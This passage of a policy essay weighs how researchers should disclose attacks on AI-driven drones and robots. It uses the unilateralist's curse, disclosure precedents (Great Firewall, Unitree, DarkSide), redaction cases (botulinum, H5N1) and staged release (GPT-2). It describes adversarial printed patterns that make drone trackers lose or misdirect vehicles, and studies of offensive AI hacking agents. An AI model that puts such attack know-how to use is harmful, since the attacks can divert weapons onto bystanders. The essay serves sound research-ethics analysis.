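Often several teams could publish similar findings. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine cases like this, where any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants what is best overall but may misjudge it. If even one of them mistakenly thinks the step is worthwhile, it happens, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. This "unilateralist's curse" can arise even when nobody is selfish and people are no more likely to overestimate the step's value than to underestimate it.

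Suppose several teams have independently found the same attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Give publication a true value of −1, where 0 means that harm and benefit cancel out. Each team estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. A team publishes if its estimate is above 0. One team makes that mistake with a probability of 0.16 and holds back with a probability of 0.84. The chance that at least one of *N* teams publishes is

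1 − 0.84^*N*.

| Number of teams | Chance that somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Every team in this example is right five times out of six, yet with four teams the harmful paper comes out half the time.

One remedy is for each team to set a higher threshold for publishing, because other teams may have had the same choice and declined, which suggests that its own estimate of the paper's value is too high. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a team should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two teams, and 1 when there are four. With four teams, this rule cuts the chance that one of them publishes the harmful paper from 50 to 9 per cent. A paper with a true value of +1 would still appear 94 per cent of the time, because only one of the four has to approve it.

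The teams could also share what they know, though telling others about an attack may itself be the risky step. They could vote, or each could imagine how the others would vote and act on the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of including people who will live with the consequences but could not publish anything themselves. For attacks on weapons, that would mean the bus drivers of Kherson and people in range of the rockets that a pattern might hide.

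The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the argument. It builds on Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that history does not clearly support the argument, since much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. They doubt that science is still so deferential, because scientists now win prizes for being first.

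Security research seems to fit that description, since researchers gain credit for publishing. This also makes the model's assumption of independent errors doubtful, because teams with the same incentives will probably make similar mistakes. A vote among them would not correct those mistakes, so outsiders' opinions would be more useful than a fifth team's.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block a paper, the most pessimistic of them decides, and useful papers stay unpublished. Giving the weapon's maker, the university and every co-author a veto would replace a bias toward publishing with a bias against it.

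### How far researchers answer for misuse

A driver who diverts a drone onto someone else bears more blame than the researcher who published the pattern. Some scientists have gone further and suggested that the uses of their work are not their concern. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) calls this attitude scientific isolationism and examines whether it can be justified.

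He starts with the arms trade. Most people think a company that sells weapons should consider what its customers are likely to do with them, even though it neither fires them nor intends any misuse. These facts may reduce its responsibility but do not remove it. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to exempt scientists from this duty needs a special reason.

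Douglas argues that researchers can judge the risk of misuse even if they can't predict exactly how people will use a discovery. Misuse is more likely if there is an obvious way to turn a finding into a weapon and known groups would like to do so. Attacks on drones meet both conditions during a war.

Douglas questions the argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else soon would, since individuals may have more influence than it assumes. In January 2012, scientists who had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and others in the field, agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A delay of that length may be enough for others to prepare defences. Douglas adds that people may have reason not to join in a collective wrong even when their own share makes no difference, as with individual carbon emissions.

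Douglas thinks the best defence is a division of moral labour. Perhaps scientists may pursue knowledge and leave misuse to regulators, just as a defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves justice to the court as a whole. But this works only if regulators do their part, and Douglas observes that research ethics bodies generally look at how scientists conduct a study, not at how others might misuse its results. The FlyTrap paper's ethics section, which leaves out armed drones, fits this pattern. Even with good regulators, Douglas thinks scientists should at least quickly assess likely uses when the risk of misuse is clear and severe.

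Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, go further and argue that scientists should sometimes avoid a project altogether when its potential for misuse is great. They were writing about biological weapons of mass destruction. A sheet that hides a van from an autonomous weapon cannot start an epidemic, so it is hard to see why nobody should study it. The case for restraint is stronger for a method that lets its user redirect a weapon at a victim of their choice or take over a whole fleet.

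Good intentions are not enough to justify publishing an attack. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) describes responsibility for dual-use research as shared, because nobody oversees how knowledge spreads once it is public, but as different for each party. Researchers have most influence at the beginning, when they decide how to produce the knowledge and can see some of its risks. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the CHAI researchers, told The Decoder that their role is to anticipate failures and "design defenses before those weaknesses are exploited". The team released its code, data and finished attacks with the paper but left testing defences to future work. Publishing attacks before testing defences is common in security research, where the maker of a civilian product wants to fix the flaws, but it is harder to justify if armed groups might use the attack first.

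*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* recommends that researchers also ask whether another approach would bring similar benefits with less risk. Such an assessment would not take the doctoral student long. She would have to find out who uses the tracking model, who might want to hide a van from it, and what the drone does after losing the van. She already knows part of the last answer, because one of her two prints made the drone follow the car behind the van.

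## Who should be told first when the flawed product is a weapon?

The doctoral student's obvious first step is to write to the drone's maker, as the FlyTrap, Banshee and DroneID teams did. Security researchers do this because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and people stay exposed until the maker repairs it. For its 2025 security conference, USENIX, an association of computing researchers, told authors to report a flaw as soon as they found it, "absent strong and convincing reasons otherwise". That is good advice when a repair protects people, but repairing a weapon may not protect them.

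Whether the student's printed sheet is of any use can depend on who hears about it first. In the invented example of the group and the weapon, suppose the maker needs two months to cut the sheet's success rate from 0.1 to 0.02. The student gives the maker 90 days before she publishes, a common deadline in computer security.

| Whom the student tells | Vehicles the sheet protects in the following year |
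|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 × 120 = 24, from the chance that the group finds the trick itself |
| The maker, then everyone after 90 days | 0.02 × 1,200 = 24, counted from publication |
| Everyone at once | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Only the group, and the maker never finds out | 0.1 × 1,200 = 120 |

If the student tells the maker first, the group receives a sheet that has almost stopped working, and is no better off than if the student had kept quiet. The figure of 120 is optimistic, because a maker that studies its drones' recordings may notice that vehicles are disappearing from them. If the retrained weapon arrives after six months, the sheet protects 72. Telling only the group at least lets the student choose an ambulance service over a militia.

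### Whether objecting to the weapon is a good enough reason

USENIX lets authors delay reporting a flaw to the maker if they show that the delay is in the best interest of "users or people in general". People in general include those under the drone, so the student has an argument. She would have to show that a repair is likely to hurt them, and her own dislike of the weapon is not evidence of that. The guidelines also warn authors against deciding first and looking for the ethical argument afterwards, which a committed opponent of autonomous weapons could easily do.

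The guidelines discuss delaying a report, but the student may never want to tell the maker. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), a proposal for computing conferences, fits her case better. It proposes that when telling the maker is inappropriate or could cause more harm, authors explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce harm.

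The closest precedent concerns censorship. Researchers found two weaknesses in the Great Firewall, the system China's government uses to block foreign websites. One meant that even moderate traffic could make the firewall much less effective at blocking a widely used protocol, according to Manning CICS, the computing school at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The other let an attacker trick the firewall into cutting off ordinary computers in China from services abroad.

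The researchers told China's national response team, CNCERT, only about the weakness that endangered bystanders, and asked it to remove the censorship mechanism instead of repairing it. According to GFW Report, they reported the weakness in January 2025 and got no reply. By mid-March, a change to the firewall had stopped the attack from working from outside China, though it still worked from inside. The researchers left the authorities to learn about the overload problem, which helped people get around the censorship, from the published paper.

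USENIX Security published the paper in 2025 under the same guidelines and gave it an honourable mention for best paper. Its reviewers evidently did not think the researchers owed the censors a full report. One paper does not settle the matter for weapons, because a truck that escapes a drone may be carrying rockets, which is more dangerous than someone getting round a firewall to read a website.

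Following this precedent, the student would tell the maker about the print that makes the drone follow the car behind, and say nothing about the one that hides the van. But disclosing the first print may also lead the maker to fix the flaw behind the second, because both exploit the same tracking model. A maker who learns of one will probably look for others, or retrain the model in a way that defeats both.

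### When the maker does not answer

A weapon maker that receives a report would probably fix the flaw if its customer cared about it. Makers of civilian robots do not always act as quickly. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. A hijacked robot could then take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

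The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the security group's notice on the flaw, records that on 20 July the company indicated a repair might take years. Unitree stopped answering that month, and the researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that the recent updates did not address the flaw it had described.

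Before going public, Makris also tried to warn a customer, Nottinghamshire Police in England. The force had begun testing one of the robots, but it ignored him. After publication, owners could at least protect themselves by switching off Bluetooth and keeping the robots on an isolated network.

Unitree has since become more responsive. When Olivier Laflamme reported new ways to take over its G1 humanoid in 2026, the company fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid $5,000. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix.

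These were civilian machines, but armies use similar ones. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* reports that robot dogs were displayed at a joint exercise of China and Cambodia in 2024, but does not name their maker. If a robot carrying a gun had the Unitree flaw, the army that owned it could switch off its Bluetooth. The people facing the robot could not do that, and publication would help them only if they could get close enough to use the attack. Anyone else who got that close could also use it to get a gun. A maker's silence is therefore a good reason to warn its customers, but a weaker reason to publish a working method for taking over an armed robot.

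### What governments do with a report

A Ukrainian engineer who found a flaw in the V2U, the Russian drone that probably picks its own targets, would tell Ukraine's armed forces rather than the drone's maker. The armed forces would try to use the flaw and keep Russia from learning of it. Coordinated disclosure has never applied between enemies, and the government of a researcher in a country at peace also has an interest in other countries' weapons.

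US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw to the product's maker or keep it for spying and military operations. The process generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. Ten of the 39 had come up for review in earlier years, so the government had held them back at first.

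These figures cannot show how often the government favours disclosure, because it does not publish the number of flaws it keeps secret. Some flaws never go through the review, and the 2023 appendix was the only one public when Zero Day published *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

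A government that received the student's sheet would probably want to fix the flaw in its own drones and leave it in an enemy's, since both may use the same open tracking model. It could retrain its own model and tell nobody else, so the sheet would still work against the enemy. This would benefit its soldiers, and might also benefit civilians whom enemy drones hunt, if the government passed the sheet on to them.

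Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand* that, since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. China's government can therefore learn of a flaw even if the researcher who found it tells only the company. The ministry passes the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, whose database partners can access them. These partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a company known to work for the military. Regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

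This matters for drones and robots because DJI and Unitree are Chinese companies. The rule covers weaknesses in software and hardware, according to The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, which could plausibly include a tracker's errors. If a pattern that fools a tracker counts as a security flaw, DJI had two days to tell the ministry about FlyTrap's umbrella. A researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese drone maker should therefore expect the Chinese state to learn of it, possibly long before the drone's owners do.

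The rule also limits whom a researcher in China can tell. Researchers may not release code that demonstrates an attack, and they may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. The rule also forbids giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. So a student in Shanghai with the same printed sheet could not lawfully send it to a foreign aid organisation.

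Evidence that China turns these reports into attacks is indirect. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and thought the rule was a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Recorded Future counted twelve such flaws in 2023 and five in 2024. It suspects that China is stockpiling them, though it acknowledges that outsiders may be seeing less. The Strategist argues that commentators have overlooked the rule's defensive purpose.

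The rule does not keep everything secret either. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that Chinese companies disclose fewer flaws than others. But VulDB, an outside body, issued 44 per cent of the entries for flaws in their products in the main international catalogue, acting on researchers' behalf.

Other governments have started to ask for early notice too. Since 11 September 2026, companies selling digital products in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy. The EU rule is much narrower than the Chinese one, which also covers flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

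### Emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team collects reports of flaws and passes them to everyone who needs to make a repair. USENIX suggests going to one, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, when a flaw is widespread. That would suit the student in one respect, because she cannot know every product that uses the open tracking model. It would also bring the repair to weapon makers she has never heard of.

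A response team is often part of a government, so telling one may not be a neutral alternative to telling the government. CNCERT receives reports of flaws from China's industry ministry. CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find. Gold Eagle sends its findings to makers through VINCE, the platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

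The White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle's purpose as finding and repairing flaws quickly, and nothing suggests that the Department of War uses it to collect flaws for attacks. Gold Eagle is still a problem for a researcher who objects to autonomous weapons, because she does not want the flaw repaired. She might do better to ask a response team to warn hospitals and ambulance services, but its procedures are designed to reach the makers and operators of computer systems.

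### The people the weapon threatens

Researchers have sometimes told the victims about a flaw without telling the maker. In December 2020 Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie found a flaw in the ransomware that a criminal gang, DarkSide, used against companies, and they quietly looked for victims to help. The antivirus company Bitdefender also found the flaw, and on 11 January 2021 it announced a free tool that let anyone unlock their files. The next day DarkSide said it had fixed the flaw, according to a ProPublica account that HSToday carried.

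Wosar and Gillespie clearly did not owe the gang a report. But they could help only the victims they managed to find, while Bitdefender's tool was available to all of them for about a day. The secret lasted about a month, until Bitdefender decided to publish, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Unlike ransomware, an army's weapon may have lawful uses, so the comparison is strongest for drones like those that hunted civilians in Kherson.

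An ambulance service could print the student's sheet the day it arrived but would have no way to test it. The International Committee of the Red Cross works on both sides of a front and needs both armies' consent to do so. If it handed out a sheet that defeated one army's drones, it could lose access to the people it helps. It would more likely tell that army about the weakness privately and ask for changes that spare ambulances, so the report would still reach the weapon's owner.

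Before she sends any details, the student could ask an aid organisation whether it can use such a sheet and whom it would have to tell. Asking takes little effort, and the answer would help her judge whether the vehicles in her calculations are likely to be ambulances.

Telling the public informs the maker, ambulance services and militias at the same time. It is the only choice that reaches people the student does not know. DarkSide repaired its ransomware overnight, so she should not count on two months before the weapon improves. A weapon will often take longer to fix than ransomware, because the maker has to collect images, retrain the model and get the new version onto drones already at the front.

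### Flaws that have no repair

A deadline pushes a maker to finish a repair. When no repair exists, as with the gyroscopes in Banshee, or a repair would take years, as Unitree estimated, the product is just as vulnerable when the 90 days run out. Even ordinary software flaws can remain after a deadline if nobody has time to repair them. By 22 May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws that its Claude Mythos model had found, and the software's maintainers had repaired 75 of them. Some of the maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

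If a weapon's flaw cannot be repaired, there is much less objection to telling the maker, because the report cannot improve the weapon. But in the invented example, the sheet could have protected up to 30 vehicles during the 90 days that the student waited. The maker might use that time to warn its customers, who could put a human operator back in charge or keep the weapon away from towns.

Advance warning is most useful when the flaw lets someone divert or take over the weapon, because bystanders are then in danger for as long as it is in use. An army that cares about them could withdraw the weapon before the details are published. If the army refuses, waiting longer does not make publication safer, and the researcher has to decide how much of the attack to publish, if any.

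## What can be held back, and what does that cost?

A paper about an attack usually contains a finding, the method behind it, and the artefacts (code, data and designs) that let others use it. For the doctoral student, the finding is that a printed sheet can make a popular tracking model lose a van. The method is how she calculated the pattern, and the artefacts are her program and a file that anyone can print. She could withhold the artefacts, publish only the finding, or release everything in stages. If she withholds something to keep it from a militia, ambulance crews and researchers who would check her results can't use it either.

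### Withholding the code

People who build AI agents that break into computer systems face a similar choice, since such an agent will attack whatever its user points it at. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented a working prototype of such an agent.

| What the authors did with the prototype | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
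| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Kept the code but printed the offensive prompts | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or restricted access, for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention release | 23 | 43% |

Some of the 23 silent teams may also have held back out of caution, so 7 per cent is a minimum. Teams that released code or prompts were more likely than the rest to mention that others could misuse the work (70 per cent against 44). They also more often offered some countermeasure, if only general security advice (41 per cent against 26). Happe and Cito found that the teams that released nothing offered no concrete countermeasure except secrecy.

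Six teams kept their program private but published the prompts, the written instructions that steer the agent, which an attacker could use directly. Including a clear photograph in a paper on a printed pattern can be the same mistake. A photograph is less accurate than the original file, though, and colour changes can weaken a pattern. The German splinter camouflage, for example, lost most of its effect when its designers changed the colours.

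Withholding code does little to stop skilled readers. The laboratory that tested road-sign attacks on real cars, for example, rebuilt all three without it.

In the invented example of the sheet, the paper's added help was 0.01 for an army and 0.08 for a group without laboratories, if every reader could use the sheet. If only some can turn what the student publishes into a working sheet, the added help shrinks in proportion.

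| What the student publishes | Armies able to use it | Added help to an army | Groups able to use it | Added help to a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file ready to print | all | 0.01 | all | 0.08 |
| The method, without file or code | all | 0.01 | a quarter | 0.02 |
| Only the finding | half | 0.005 | 1 in 20 | 0.004 |

Withholding the file takes away three-quarters of the group's benefit but none of the army's. That is worthwhile if the student is more concerned about militias than about helping ambulance services, but it doesn't protect against armies. The Banshee researchers' decision to withhold their control software has the same limitation.

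Withholding the code also gives less protection over time. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers to consider how hazardous information may become as techniques get cheaper. The freelancers in Russia wrote their drone swarm software with an AI coding tool, which suggests that rebuilding code from a paper is getting easier. If three-quarters of groups could rebuild it, the added help from publishing the method would rise from 0.02 to 0.06.

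Reviewers who cannot run the code have to trust the authors' description of it. Descriptions can miss bugs like the one in the drone detector from Kigali, which gave a "critical" threat score for plain background noise. Its developer found the bug by testing, and a careful reader of the paper would probably not have noticed it. A conference could let its reviewers run an attack confidentially, but researchers elsewhere still could not test it on another tracker, which is the test that matters most for weapons.

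### Publishing only the finding

Publishing only the finding also withholds how the attack works. Treaty negotiators and buyers lose little, since the finding is most of what they need. Other researchers lose a lot, as a case from medicine shows.

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They found it in a sample from a sick baby and believed no available antitoxin worked against it. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

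The team had also withheld the bacteria that produced the toxin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for them in 2011, to test the existing antitoxins, and received them in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Federal officials had not advised withholding the sequence. The journal's editors had expected the team to share bacteria and data with reputable scientists, but could not enforce this.

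Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new without access to the materials. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School wanted at least part of the sequence, because laboratories needed it to recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. Rummel told NPR that the lead scientist, Stephen Arnon, had suggested he search Google for Iran and botulinum.

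By December 2014, less than a year after it got the bacteria, the CDC had found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against the toxin, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Susan Maslanka of the CDC suggested to CIDRAP that the California team had used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues later confirmed the CDC's result with the purified toxin in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016).

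The secrecy therefore probably delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked. The lack of the bacteria seems to have mattered more than the lack of the sequence, because the CDC's test needed the toxin itself. The sequence could have helped too, since Johnson said his laboratory could have used the gene to make the toxin and study it. If the CDC had received the bacteria when it first asked, it might have had the answer before the alarming paper came out.

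The alarm had some basis, however. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antitoxin neutralises this toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than it does the standard toxins.

If the student published only her finding, other people would be in Johnson's position. An ambulance service could not tell whether the sheet works, and neither could a general deciding whether to keep using the drone. Other laboratories could not have tested the road-sign attacks on real cars if the inventors had published only their success rates.

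### Who may see the rest

Redaction, or removing sensitive details before publication, does less damage if people with a good reason can still get those details. The botulinum bacteria eventually reached other laboratories under existing US rules on who may handle dangerous germs. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, thought the redaction had worked in that respect, but argued that the team should also have shared the sequence under confidential agreements. Instead, other scientists had to work it out again from the bacteria.

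The board had faced the same problem in 2011, when Keim was its chair. Two laboratories had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the board had no legal power over the papers describing this work, but US officials asked for its recommendation. In December all 23 members voted to advise *Nature* and *Science* to cut the details most useful for misuse and give them only to researchers who needed them. The journals and authors agreed. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), *Science* insisted on a written government plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked.

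In March 2012 the board changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. New information in the revised papers had made the viruses look less dangerous. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job.

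Since 1985, the US government has treated fundamental research as either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* concludes that this ruled out redaction unless export controls applied. Classifying the flu papers was impractical because the laboratories had done the work in the open. Ron Fouchier, one of the lead researchers, had also presented his experiment at a conference in Malta that September. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, since a public row shows would-be attackers which approach experts consider dangerous.

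A file that prints a pattern would be even harder to share selectively than a flu sequence. Most governments could agree that a national public health laboratory has a good reason to study H5N1, but Russia and Ukraine would not agree on who has a good reason to hide trucks from drones. A university could share the file with a few organisations it trusts, but it would have to choose them itself and keep the file safe in the meantime. Arnon worried that anyone could request the toxin's sequence under California's public records law, and that hackers would try to steal it. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

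### Letting others check part of the work

Researchers who withhold an attack can still publish more than a success rate. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents are better at attacking flawed software or repairing it. Some of the flaws were real and still unfixed. The team published anonymised outcomes and the scripts that turn them into the paper's tables, but withheld the target programs, the exploit instructions, the repairs and the logs of what the agents did. It also replaced the names of some types of flaw with numbers so that readers could not guess where to look.

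Anyone can check the arithmetic in the tables. But outsiders cannot tell whether the scores are fair, because Heldt and colleagues wrote the scoring programs themselves and withheld the detailed rules. Outsiders also cannot rerun the experiments from what is public, though researchers can request controlled access to do so. The team expects to withhold the material only until coordinated disclosure is complete, but it has a reason to keep the tasks private for longer, because future AI models might learn published solutions instead of solving the problems.

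The student could similarly publish the drone's height and angle in each trial, the version of the tracking model and the moment it lost the van. She could blank out the sheet in the video and include trials with a sheet of random colours. Readers could then see whether the pattern did anything that an ordinary sheet would not, and whether it worked from far enough away to matter. Heldt and colleagues also published a list of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. If the student published the hash of her pattern file, anyone who received the file later could confirm that she had not altered it.

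This would mainly help lawmakers, buyers and other researchers decide how seriously to take her claim. It would not let an ambulance service use the sheet.

### When the idea is the attack

For some attacks, an editor couldn't remove everything useful from a paper without also removing the finding. Once people know that a drone may obey writing it sees, they can start trying out signs. Russian crews apparently needed only the idea that strange paint might confuse a detector.

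The student's sheet is different, because most people who hear that a printed pattern can hide a van still could not calculate one. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous capability to a puzzle and argue that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. For roof patterns, that piece is probably a method for making one design work on many vehicles and from many heights, which researchers have found much harder than fooling a detector in a single image. The student could leave out that method and still explain why the tracker fails.

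Failure-First, a small independent project on the safety of embodied AI, suggests scoring an attack before deciding how much to publish. The four factors are how severe the physical harm could be, how easily others could reproduce the attack, whether a defence exists, and whether disclosure would help attackers or defenders more. Researchers would publish the least dangerous attacks normally, but for the most dangerous they would describe the type of weakness and withhold the working details. The scores are judgements, and the project acknowledges that people could score the same attack differently.

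The scheme is hard to apply when the idea itself is the attack. One attack in the project's most dangerous category is an ordinary sentence that becomes harmful because of where the robot is, so there are no technical details to withhold. The scheme also counts the lack of a defence as a reason for caution. But a defence would let a disabled weapon work again, so the lack of one may be a reason to publish. A researcher who used the scores would first have to decide whether "defender" means the weapon's owner or the people it threatens.

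If nothing can usefully be cut from the paper, the researcher has to choose between publishing it and staying silent, perhaps after telling a few people privately. According to Lewis and colleagues, whether potential misusers would think of a simple idea anyway depends on who they are. If they are a few sophisticated organisations, they probably know it already and publishing does little harm. If there are many unsophisticated ones, some may never think of even an easy idea on their own.

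### Releasing in stages

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 is the best-known case of staged release in AI. In February 2019 the company released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that each delay gave OpenAI time to study how people used the smaller versions.

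OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access, some under legal agreements. One studied how extremists might misuse GPT-2, and another studied how easily it could fool readers. In May the company published text samples from all four versions so that others could build detectors without the larger models.

OpenAI watched online forums for misuse and found some discussion, which it attributed to media attention, but no sign that anyone was building anything substantial. This does not prove the delay prevented harm, since perhaps few people would have misused the full model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily observe governments and skilled criminals. They expected the staged release to affect mainly less skilled users, much as withholding code does.

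Other people also influenced the timing. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student at the Technical University of Munich made a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. By the end, OpenAI considered secrecy pointless because motivated people could reproduce the rest from the method it had described and the smaller models it had released.

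A physical attack does not come in sizes as a language model does. The student could release a weaker pattern first, perhaps one that works only on an outdated tracker, but the weapon's maker would learn from it what to fix. Delaying the language model gave people who wanted to detect fake text time to prepare, but a public delay here would give the maker time to repair the weapon. Releasing the sheet to gradually wider groups makes more sense, if the first group is one the weapon threatens.

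Suppose she gives the file to an ambulance service whose vehicles meet the weapon 100 times a month, and publishes it three months later. As before, the maker needs two months after learning of the sheet to cut the sheet's success rate from 0.1 to 0.02.

| Release | Vehicles the sheet protects in a year |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Ambulance service first, everyone after three months | 30 + 20 + 14 = 64 |
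| The same plan, but the file leaks after 12 days | 4 + 20 + 19 = 43 |

A leak removes almost all of the advantage of holding something back. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues found when they weighed how many partners to admit. If each recipient independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is 19 per cent with four recipients and 64 per cent with twenty. Testing the sheet properly might require sharing the file with four laboratories. Protecting a region's ambulances would require sharing it with many more people, and drones could film the sheets on the roofs.

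Someone also has to choose the first recipients. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a large AI model. The board is meant to reassure outside auditors that they will not lose access if they publish unflattering results. For attacks on weapons, such a board could also keep a researcher from favouring the side she supports, but its members would have to agree on who deserves protection.

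Staged release also needs an end. A reviewer of the botulinum paper agreed that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of releasing the sequence immediately, but recommended publishing everything after a year or two, once countermeasures existed. Keim suggested a sunset clause, which would force the release of withheld information after a set time, or a neutral third party to hold the data. A fixed date is easier to enforce than a promise to publish once a repair exists, since some products may never be repaired, as Banshee's gyroscopes show.

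It can also be hard to tell whether a repair works. In experiments by Heldt and colleagues, AI agents changed flawed software until the original attack failed, and the researchers then tried other attacks. At least one of these succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18 per cent, although some tests involved unfinished repairs. A researcher who releases an attack on a civilian drone as soon as the maker reports a fix may therefore still put the drone's users at risk. If weapon makers' repairs are as incomplete, a variation on the student's sheet might still work after the original has failed.

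### What robotics researchers propose

Much of the advice on openness in robotics concerns designs and software that somebody could turn into a weapon. Righetti and Boulanin want the field to stop thinking of research as either open or closed. Besides cutting details and releasing work in stages, they suggest restricting access to trusted people, publishing a version with fewer capabilities, and using licences that forbid harmful uses. They also suggest building in technical limits such as geofencing, which is software that confines a machine to certain areas. They consider indiscriminate secrecy very damaging.

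Several of these measures suit a robot better than an attack on one. Geofencing can't limit where people use an attack printed on paper. A licence would let the author sue people who break its terms or deny them software updates, but a printed sheet needs no updates, and a militia would probably ignore a lawsuit.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest judging the risk by scoring the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 each, then multiplying the scores. Likelihood depends partly on how "misuse-ready" the work is. A theoretical paper takes much more effort to misuse than a finished program, and even experts may struggle to reuse code that hasn't been properly tested and documented. The student's second print, which makes the drone follow the car behind, is easy to use and could get someone killed, so it might score 3 × 3 = 9. The one that hides the van might score 3 × 2 =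 6. Both scores count as high risk.

The grid measures only harm, and Righetti and Boulanin would weigh the benefits separately. Weighing them matters a great deal here, because the ease of use that raises the harm score would also make the sheet useful to an ambulance crew.

They also propose that professional societies sort robotics research into risk levels. Low-risk work would need no special handling, medium-risk work would need some screening and restricted access, and high-risk work would need further safeguards. Mainstream journals and conferences would refuse work in the worst category. The system would need clear rules to stop laboratories, companies and governments from using it as an excuse to withhold their research. In their companion essay for IEEE Spectrum, they add that the community should oversee whoever does the screening.

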